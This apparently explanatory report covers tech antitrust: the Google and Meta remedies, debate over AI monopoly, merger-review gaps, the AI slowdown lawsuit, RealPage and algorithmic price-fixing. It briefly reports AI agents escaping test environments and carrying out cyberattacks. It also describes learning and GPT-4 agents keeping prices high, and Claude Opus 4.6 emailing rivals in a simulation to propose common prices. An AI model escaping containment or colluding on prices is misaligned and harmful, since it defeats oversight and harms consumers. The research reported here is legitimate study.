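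Neither order has worked quickly. On 7 May 2026, Google failed to get a stay in the search case, so it had to keep preparing to share its data and results during the appeal. But on 30 October, nearly a year after his final order, Mehta said he was worried about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

The advertising case has not reached that stage. On 2 October the two sides filed competing drafts of the final judgment. The government wanted AdX connected to Prebid within six months, while Google wanted twelve, plus up to two more years to apply the remedies abroad. They also disagreed about who should nominate candidates for monitor. Nothing takes effect until 60 days after Brinkema signs, and in mid-November the parties were still working on the text, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

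### The Microsoft and Meta cases

In an earlier case, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft in June 2000 to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for the rest of its software. A year later the D.C. Circuit agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it reversed the breakup because Jackson had taken no evidence on remedies, had barely explained his choice, and had given journalists private interviews about the case. The appeals court also rejected part of his ruling on liability, so the remedy no longer matched the offence.

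The government then gave up on a breakup and settled. A new judge approved the conduct remedy in November 2002, four and a half years after the suit, about as long as the federal case against Standard Oil took. Mehta and Brinkema both held full hearings on remedies, so neither is likely to be reversed for the kind of procedural mistakes Jackson made. But they also inherited the appeals court's demand in his case for clearer proof of causation.

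The FTC's case against Meta never reached the remedy stage. The agency sued in December 2020, arguing that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove possible rivals. It had reviewed both deals and had not stopped them. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, where Meta had few competitors. Judge James Boasberg required the agency to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of judgment, regardless of whether it had held one when it bought the two companies.

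Boasberg found that by then Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent on Instagram, looking at content from friends. Much of what they watched was video like TikTok's. Once he counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, Meta no longer had monopoly power (Morgan 2026, *Looking Ahead on US Antitrust Enforcement and Tech*). The ruling does not establish that the purchases were harmless. The FTC might have won if a court had looked at the market in, for example, 2015, but an agency that waits eight years to sue has to prove its case in the market as it is by then.

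Timing explains much of the difference between Meta's result and Google's. TikTok had grown large before Boasberg ruled, and its competition led him to find that Meta was not a monopolist. AI chatbots became serious competitors to Google too late to affect the finding of liability in the search case, but in time to affect the remedy.

### Too late, or wisely limited?

Federal agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Morgan warns that if courts keep refusing structural remedies, enforcers may win cases without changing the markets much.

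Some publishers think the remedies in Google's advertising case have come too late. AdExchanger's *The Google Antitrust Remedies Are Too Little, Too Late* reports the view that the order might have helped a decade ago, when banner ads made up most of the advertising that publishers sold by automated auction. The order covers only "open web display advertising", which excludes connected television, audio and retailers' sites. Meanwhile AI search, of which Google is also a major provider, is taking readers away from publishers. A European case over Google's search ads on other websites has moved even more slowly. The European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019 over contracts from 2006 to 2016. A court annulled the fine in 2024, and in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended reopening the case.

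Others saw merit in the judges' restraint. Melamed (2025) argues in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* that Mehta largely fitted the remedy to the offence and was right not to order a breakup, though he finds inconsistencies in the treatment of the default contracts. Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, wanted tougher terms from Brinkema but saw an advantage in avoiding years of appeals and then years of managing a sale. She expected relief "immediately". That looks optimistic because both orders have progressed slowly, though a sale would probably have taken even longer.

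New competitors weakened Meta's position without help from a court, but it is less clear that new technology will reduce Google's power where the judges declined to. During the advertising case, Google pointed out that rival exchanges, working through Prebid, already won 58 per cent of American open-web display impressions, according to the National Law Review. But the judge found that AdX had still been able to act as a monopolist. The decline of banner ads also shrinks the business that the order covers, but this doesn't necessarily reduce Google's power, because the company sells ads in many of the places where the money is going. Advertising still brought in about 73 per cent of the $403 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2025.

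*Behavioral Antitrust Realism* argues that Mehta's decision makes conduct remedies the preferred tool and turns judges into "quasi-regulators" who must continuously monitor a company's behaviour. The arguments over connection deadlines and the choice of monitor are early examples of that work. A breakup also needs supervision, but mostly only until the new owners are in place.

The largest open question is whether Google may keep paying to be the default search engine. The Department of Justice and the states gave notice of appeal in February 2026, and MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they want the D.C. Circuit to end Google's revenue sharing with Apple and others. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) quotes the states' argument that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults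 with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the court to overturn the liability ruling as well, arguing that it earned its position. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the court will hear this case and the FTC's appeal against Meta in January 2027, more than six years after both suits began.

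## AI developers under competition law

The cases against Google and Meta concerned markets that had formed years before chatbots became popular. In AI, governments could still make rules before anyone has an entrenched monopoly, but legal scholars disagree about whether they should. American enforcers have been asking AI companies about their deals and the safety of their products. A group of customers has also sued four leading developers, alleging that they agreed to slow down.

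### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, want rules set in advance. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application. When they wrote, it used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. New applications seem to appear every day, but a few companies control the layers below. Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for graphics chips used in AI. Only Samsung could make chips as small and powerful as TSMC's, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines needed to make the smallest chips, for up to $200 million each. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

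In earlier work, Narechania described machine learning as a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two, however the two divide the work. A developer pays once to train a model, no matter how many questions it later answers, so a second developer who trains a similar model duplicates most of the expense. A popular model also brings in more user data, which may improve the next version and attract still more users.

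Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that antitrust cases can deal with this. Cases take years and address one company's conduct at a time, and courts have narrowed the relevant doctrines over the past forty years. Waiting would also give AI companies time to gain political influence and weaken any later rules. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the layers depend on one another in much the same way however good the models get. They would borrow from the law of railways and utilities, which can stop a company from owning several layers, make it serve all customers on equal terms, or limit its prices.

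Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute this for models but mostly leave aside chips and cloud computing. Their main premise is that followers can catch up cheaply. Doubling a model's performance takes far more than double the computing power, so a model nearly as good as the best one costs much less to train. By one estimate they cite, the cost of reaching a given level of performance also halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure omits its research costs. Goldstein and Salib respond that OpenAI's figure also omits research costs, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's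 method.

They also think training is cheap compared with the market it opens up. By their rough figures, OpenAI could spend $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, and take in more than $10 billion. They argue that user data no longer matters much, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that worked. A rival therefore needs good practice problems more than a large user base. Since some people prefer Claude's manner and others ChatGPT's, several developers could survive even if one were cheaper.

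If a natural monopoly did emerge, Goldstein and Salib would still do nothing about it for now. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from the result. A regulator that set prices would reduce that profit. It would also have to judge which technical approach deserved support, and even leading researchers disagree about that. Developers might then invest less, and buyers could end up paying more for worse models than they would without regulation. Goldstein and Salib direct this argument at price and quality regulation. They object less to measures that add competitors, though they doubt that a publicly funded developer would achieve much.

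The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Goldstein and Salib accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than the market for models, and that a chip or cloud company might collect the profits that competing developers give up. Similarly, Narechania and Sitaraman point out that developers of free, openly available models still need chips and data centres from the dominant suppliers. Goldstein and Salib have the better evidence on the market for models, where prices have fallen and newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, but it does not settle who will hold power in the industry as a whole.

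Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which AI companies become enormously powerful even though competition works well. In this scenario, by 2045 four companies have automated about 6 per cent of a world economy six times its present size. Each has $10 trillion in annual revenue but keeps only 1 per cent as profit, because rivals would undercut any higher price. A court could not easily call any of them a monopolist, even though each would be doing about 1.5 per cent of the world's work. Goldstein and Salib would leave such problems to regulation and taxation.

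### Deals that escape merger review

Merger review covers only acquisitions, so it would not have stopped those four companies either if they had grown by building data centres and running more copies of their own systems. Some AI companies have obtained much of what an acquisition provides without formally making one.

In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a large company hires a start-up's founders and main engineers and pays for a nonexclusive licence to its technology. The start-up continues to exist and may license the same technology to others. According to Mondaq, companies often do not have to report such a deal under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, because a nonexclusive licence combined with job offers is not a purchase of voting shares, assets or an interest in an unincorporated business. Antitrust agencies can still challenge a deal that did not require a report, but they may first learn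 of it from the news, after the engineers have moved.

In December 2025 Nvidia made such a deal with Groq, a start-up whose chips run trained models quickly. It agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders, including the chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* calls this a purchase, which is understandable given the price and the chief executive's move. In February 2026 a group of senators asked the agencies to investigate arrangements like this one, which they called devices to "evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

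Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January that companies had turned to these deals partly because the previous administration was so hostile to acquisitions. He added that his agency was examining whether companies should have reported some of them. The Justice Department has since explored whether Nvidia, after the Groq deal, offered larger allocations of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report. If Nvidia did, the government might have a monopolisation case, but it would have to prove much more than in a merger review.

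Minority stakes raise a different difficulty, because an investor with a small stake may still influence a developer, especially if it also supplies the developer's computing power. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic, without taking over either company. Goldstein and Salib see little danger in such influence, since Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. In 2024, the FTC opened an inquiry into how these partnerships might affect competition (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Nvidia has also invested in both developers, which are major users of its chips.

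Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition, so the government can examine it before it closes. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share millions of open models and datasets. Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy the company for about $12.93 billion, as Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B* reported. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia.

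Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face mainly distributes models, so the deal would not remove a major competitor. The Justice Department has instead asked whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and use it to harm rivals. For example, Nvidia might make popular models easier to run on its own chips than on chips from Advanced Micro Devices. This also matters for Goldstein and Salib's argument, because the cheap followers they count on include the makers of open models, who reach developers through platforms like Hugging Face.

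Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised to keep the platform open to all chips and clouds and not to require customers to use Nvidia's own, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. The Justice Department could make such promises enforceable through a settlement or sue to block the deal, but it was still asking questions at the time of the Reuters report. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department has been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for about three years without bringing a case.

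Recent decisions suggest that the deal will probably go through. Mondaq found that large technology and AI deals that secured inputs, infrastructure or distribution had drawn little in-depth review and no enforcement action. In February 2026 the Justice Department cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, the two largest stock-photo companies, partly because AI image generators were becoming serious competitors. As in the Google search case, American officials treated AI as a reason to expect more competition. British regulators approved the merger only on condition that Shutterstock sell its editorial business.

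### Pressure on the enforcers

On 12 February 2026, the American antitrust agencies lost a leader, and a federal court in Texas struck down their expanded merger form. The form had been in use for only a year and required companies to hand over many more documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had challenged it, and the court held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not adequately justified the extra work. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, so by March companies were filing on the old, nearly fifty-year-old form. The FTC considers that form inadequate for modern deals and is weighing a replacement.

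The same day, Gail Slater announced that she was leaving as head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division after less than a year. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that she was ousted after lobbyists close to President Trump's movement bypassed her team to press for an end to a monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. The department later settled the case on terms that critics found too generous. Slater's acting replacement, Omeed Assefi, defended the settlement and said of the lobbying, "Lobbyists weren't created in 2025." But several states had continued the case without the department, and in April a jury found that Live Nation had broken the law. The verdict shows that the case the department gave up was strong enough to win, though it doesn't prove that lobbying produced the settlement.

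Assefi left at the end of June. By late November the division had no confirmed head, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), and the Senate had not voted on Trump's nominee, Adam Candeub.

The FTC has also come under closer presidential control. Congress allowed the president to dismiss its commissioners only for cause, but in March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without claiming any. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and that September the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss at will have a reason to avoid cases he dislikes, and companies have a reason to lobby him instead of the commission. Nvidia illustrates the concern, though nothing shows that it has benefited. Huang has travelled with Trump on a diplomatic visit, and Trump has disclosed owning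 Nvidia stock, but Reuters found no sign that Trump was involved in the investigation.

States have taken over some antitrust enforcement. Colorado and Washington now require companies to notify them of certain mergers, and twelve state attorneys general sued to block Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department declined to. They settled the case in exchange for promises about the companies' conduct, and the merger closed in October. State enforcement makes it harder to stop a case by lobbying federal officials, but a state has fewer resources than the Justice Department for a long lawsuit against a company of Nvidia's size.

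### Consumer protection and cases over conduct

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered METR, which evaluates AI models, and that the agency expected to demand information within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents, systems that perform tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

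The FTC's investigation concerns possible harm to consumers from unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC enforces both competition law and consumer protection law, and it doesn't need to define a market or prove monopoly power in a consumer protection case. So it could act against a small developer, or against a large one that had grown without acquisitions. But it would have to show that consumers were misled or treated unfairly, so consumer protection law does little to check a company that becomes powerful while treating its customers well. The agency hasn't said whether it has found any violations.

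Companies that lose business to AI have had little success with their own antitrust claims. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over the AI summaries that appear above its search results. They claimed that Google listed publishers only if they accepted the summaries, which took away readers and revenue. Judge Mehta, who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist in search, dismissed both suits on the day the FTC confirmed its investigation. He wrote that the publishers had shown only an "expectation" of traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement". The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews* reports that he had some sympathy for them, but thought it was for legislators to deal with the economic harm that innovation can cause.

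European regulators have moved faster in at least one case. In the first half of 2026, the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta in its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI. Such measures, which Mondaq calls rare, require a company to change its conduct while the investigation continues. This can keep a rival from going out of business before the final decision.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

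On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

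The suit applies an ordinary antitrust argument to a safety measure. If four carmakers agreed to delay better engines, few people would doubt that their customers had a complaint. An agreement to delay more capable AI has the same form, even if the companies sincerely want to prevent a disaster. American courts have been reluctant to accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

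The subscribers must first prove there was an agreement. They point to the statements of 12 September and to an earlier one from July, in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. This evidence looks weak, because executives who publicly praise a proposal haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and the July signatories were asking for government action. Regular meetings at which rivals set a common pace would be much stronger evidence.

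The subscribers must also show that the slowdown harmed them. A federal court in Michigan recently dismissed the state's similar claim that oil companies had conspired since 1979 to delay renewable energy. The court found most of the alleged harms too indirect and saw little legal support for the theory that the companies had reduced innovation. The AI subscribers are in a better position because they buy directly from the companies they are suing. But they would still have to estimate how much an unreleased model would have been worth to them.

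The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that antitrust law leaves plenty of room for safety. Any company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. They object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, which would let a few profit-seeking companies decide how much safety the public gets. The companies might also use an agreement to protect their lead. The state newspaper *China Daily* made a similar complaint, comparing Amodei's proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list.

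This defence works well if governments are willing to regulate. If they aren't, each company must choose between slowing down alone and keeping up with its rivals, which is the problem the July statement described. Amodei foresaw the legal difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting the work. He may be right about sharing safety research or test results, which need not limit what anyone sells, but a joint limit on how fast models improve is much harder to defend.

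The Trump administration rejected the idea of an exemption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and the president called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". The agencies could offer a narrower answer through new guidance on collaboration between competitors, on which they asked for public comment in February 2026. In April Assefi said he was open to "creative solutions" for AI companies, though he also promised to crack down on unlawful collaboration. Companies would learn from new guidance what the agencies intend to challenge, but private plaintiffs could still sue and recover three times their losses if they win. That risk alone may make company lawyers cautious about joint safety work while the case continues.

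SpaceXAI has tried to leave the case by invoking arbitration, in which a private arbitrator would decide the claims against it. Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed this in late October. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

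## RealPage and prices set by software

The subscribers suing AI developers over a slowdown must prove that the companies agreed to it, just as anyone who accuses sellers of fixing prices must prove an agreement. Sellers who wanted to keep prices high together usually had to talk to one another, which left evidence such as letters, minutes and witnesses. Many landlords, hotels and petrol stations now get their prices from software, which may keep prices just as high without competitors talking to one another.

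### How RealPage recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for flats. A landlord without it can see the rents that nearby buildings advertise, but not what their tenants agreed to pay. RealPage collected such private information from its customers and used it in setting their competitors' rents. According to the Justice Department, the software also had features that limited rent cuts and aligned competing landlords' prices, and RealPage held meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

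A landlord with empty flats normally worries that a neighbour will cut rents first. The worry fades if the neighbour uses the same pricing program, which has both landlords' figures and tends to limit cuts. In National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), RealPage's side argues that pooling data instead led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because the data included rents that were typically lower than advertised ones. That is possible, since a program with only advertised rents would start from figures that were too high, but it doesn't explain why the software needed features that limited cuts.

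Morgan traces the government's settlement to a 2022 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Tenants sued, and in 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss their case. The Justice Department filed its own suit in August 2024. According to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, the suit claimed that RealPage had helped landlords coordinate. It also made a monopolisation claim, alleging that RealPage had used its large pool of private data and its contract terms to entrench its position.

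The two sides announced a settlement on 24 November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. It would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent. The company could still train its models on such data once it was at least 12 months old, but the models could not estimate price effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and help the government in its case against property managers who had used the software. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025) adds that a monitor would watch the company for three years.

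The settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025). One critic in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called it "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems exaggerated, because the complaint centred on the use of competitors' current data. Still, competing landlords may continue to take advice from the same program, and the settlement does nothing for tenants who have already overpaid. Some of them may recover money through the state suits and the Tennessee class action, which continued, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that nine states have also reached a $7 million settlement with a national property manager.

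Enforcers had no trouble identifying who was responsible, because RealPage sold the software under its own name and the landlords had signed contracts for it. Even so, three years passed between ProPublica's investigation and the settlement.

### When matching prices is legal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so the same high price can be legal or criminal depending on how the sellers arrived at it. Suppose there are two petrol stations across the road from each other. One raises its price, and the other sees the new sign and does the same because it no longer has to compete with the lower price. Neither owner has broken the law, but both could have gone to prison if they had arranged the increase by phone.

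A law against the first kind of increase would be hard to obey, because the second owner can't avoid seeing the sign, and a judge would have to tell him what he should have charged without seeing it. The distinction can still look arbitrary to a driver, who pays the same either way.

An agreement on prices can be illegal even if it isn't binding. In 1960 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a California car dealers' association that had sent its members a price list. The dealers were free to depart from the list, but they had agreed to use it as the starting point for bargaining with customers. Sellers can also fix prices without dealing with one another directly. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, each seller (a spoke) deals with the same supplier or agent (the hub). A court will treat this as price-fixing only if there is also a "rim", an agreement that connects the sellers.

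People outside a conspiracy rarely have direct proof that competitors agreed with one another, so courts let them rely on circumstantial evidence. They must show that the sellers acted alike and also point to what judges call "plus factors", which make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Examples are a motive to conspire, conduct that would cost a seller money unless its competitors did the same, and signs of an ordinary conspiracy, such as exchanges of confidential information.

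### The Las Vegas and Atlantic City hotels

Two groups of hotel guests have tested these rules in lawsuits over the same pricing software, Rainmaker, which the company Cendyn now owns. Hotels give Rainmaker their private room prices and occupancy figures, and it recommends a rate for each room. Both groups pointed to Cendyn's own statement that hotels accept its recommendations 90 per cent of the time. The guests in Las Vegas lost, but those in Atlantic City have won the right to continue their case.

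The Las Vegas guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim during the appeal. Their remaining argument was that each hotel's separate contract with Cendyn restrained trade, because prices rose after the hotels signed. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all then sell a later check-out time, but each would still want to take customers from the others. A hotel might follow the software's advice simply because it trusts the advice.

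The judges noted that the guests had not accused Cendyn of using one hotel's confidential data in its recommendations to another. In a footnote, they wrote that their analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared such data among the hotels. They also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives someone else binding control over its prices. That question will matter more as sellers let software set prices without human approval.

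The Atlantic City guests did claim that the data was pooled. They said Rainmaker processed each casino hotel's current private figures along with its competitors', and that every hotel knew this. Hotels could override a recommendation, but Cendyn told them to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances" and scored them on how often they did.

The guests also had figures suggesting that the hotels had stopped competing. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 per cent while room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. In 2022 they rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. This would be odd for casinos competing for guests, because they make most of their money from gambling and have traditionally kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, was an exception. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy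 mostly rose.

A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, partly because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, revived it in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The appeals judges thought the adoption dates mattered little, since all the hotels were using Rainmaker by the time the alleged conspiracy began. They acknowledged that in a market with few sellers, a motive to conspire and a reluctance to cut prices may show only that the sellers can see one another's prices, so they relied heavily on the alleged exchange of private data. The guests did not have to explain how the algorithm used the data, which would have been nearly impossible before they saw Cendyn's records.

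Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, stress that two courts reached opposite results on the same software and very similar facts, which might interest the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the rulings are largely compatible, because the Atlantic City guests claimed what the judges in the Las Vegas case had found missing. The second reading seems better, given the footnote. Holland & Knight (2026) also sees a consensus forming among courts that a claim can survive if competitors gave private data to a software company that pooled it to recommend prices.

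In the Atlantic City ruling, the court assumed that the guests' claims were true and let them look for evidence. It did not decide whether the hotels had conspired. Santoni (2026) reported in October, in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*, that the court had refused the casinos' request to reconsider.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A court can look for pooled data, but economists have found that pricing programs can arrive at high prices without sharing any. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

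Their standard market is easy to restate as two shops. Each shop pays $1 for a product, and 1,000 shoppers a day buy from one shop, buy from the other, or buy nothing. If the shops charge p₁ and p₂, the first shop's share of the shoppers is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. A shop that raises its price loses only some of its customers, because others prefer its version of the product. One can use this formula to work out what each shop sells and earns at any pair of prices.

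| | Price | Daily sales per shop | Daily profit per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | $1.47 | 471 | $223 |
| Learned by the programs | about $1.77 | 418 | $320 |
| Monopoly | $1.92 | 365 | $337 |

At the competitive price, neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge. Two separate owners would find that price hard to maintain, because either could drop to $1.66 and make $412 that day, while the other's profit fell to $200. But if the other shop then went back to $1.47 and stayed there, the shop that cut first would gain $75 once and lose $114 every day after that. A shop that expects this response has a good reason not to cut its price.

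The programs in the experiment used a method called Q-learning. Each chose among 15 prices based only on what both sellers had charged in the previous round. For each possible pair of previous prices, it stored an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it might charge next. It updated these estimates as profits came in. At first it often chose prices at random, but over time it did so less and chose the price with the highest estimate more often.

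In the researchers' main example, the programs ended up 85 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. The learned price in the table is the price that would earn the shops that much if both charged it. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to about their earlier levels. This response is important evidence because a mere failure to learn that undercutting is profitable would not explain it. The profit figure fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

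### Would it happen in a real market?

Critics object that this market was too simple and the training too long. In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down. A shop that changed its price every minute would take more than a year and a half to complete that many, and its costs and demand would have to stay constant throughout. Real sellers also use different software from one another and face new competitors. Better software may even encourage competition. The Atlantic City opinion cites the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that more accurate forecasts make a seller more tempted to undercut when it expects customers to accept high prices.

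One reply is that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it on customers. Adapting to the real market might then take much less time than learning from scratch. This is plausible, but it assumes the simulation resembles the market well enough.

Software that could set prices became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a 2020 working paper. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to competitors. Profit margins rose by about 9 per cent on average at the stations that seemed to have adopted it, but not at those with no local competitor. In local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and didn't change if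 only one did.

Better pricing alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because stations with no competitor should then have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which would fit programs that were learning. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and stations that chose to buy it may have differed from the rest. They tried to correct for this with the decisions of the brands' headquarters, which individual stations don't control. The study still can't show what the programs were doing.

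Language models weaken the objection about training, because their general training already covers a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran pairs of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for 300 rounds in a market much like the one above. Each agent received past prices and profits and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price. How much they charged depended heavily on the exact instructions. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a reminder that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more.

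The agents' notes expressed concern about starting a price war, and the researchers found that this concern helped keep prices up. A human manager who wrote the same thing privately would have broken no law, so such notes may be of little use to a lawyer as evidence.

A newer model has gone further than GPT-4, which is now more than three years old. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, reported on a contest in which several models operated competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its three competitors, $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and they raised their prices. This was one simulation, but it suggests that current agents may openly arrange the kind of price coordination that earlier programs reached without communicating. Open coordination is easier for the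 law to deal with, since the emails would be good evidence of an agreement.

### High prices with no agreement to find

The harder case is a pair of sellers whose programs learned separately from public prices. The German stations came close to this. They have to report every price change to a government office, which passes the figures to price-comparison apps for drivers, and competitors' software can read them too. An economist might be able to show that prices are too high, but investigators might find no messages, pooled data or plan in either company's files. Each owner could truthfully say that they had only told the software to maximise profit.

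In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed changing the law to ban certain kinds of pricing program outright, such as one that punishes a competitor for cutting its price. Investigators can rerun a program with different prices and record its responses, which they can't do with a manager's past decisions. Deciding which programs to ban would be difficult, because one that matches a competitor's price cut may simply be competing.

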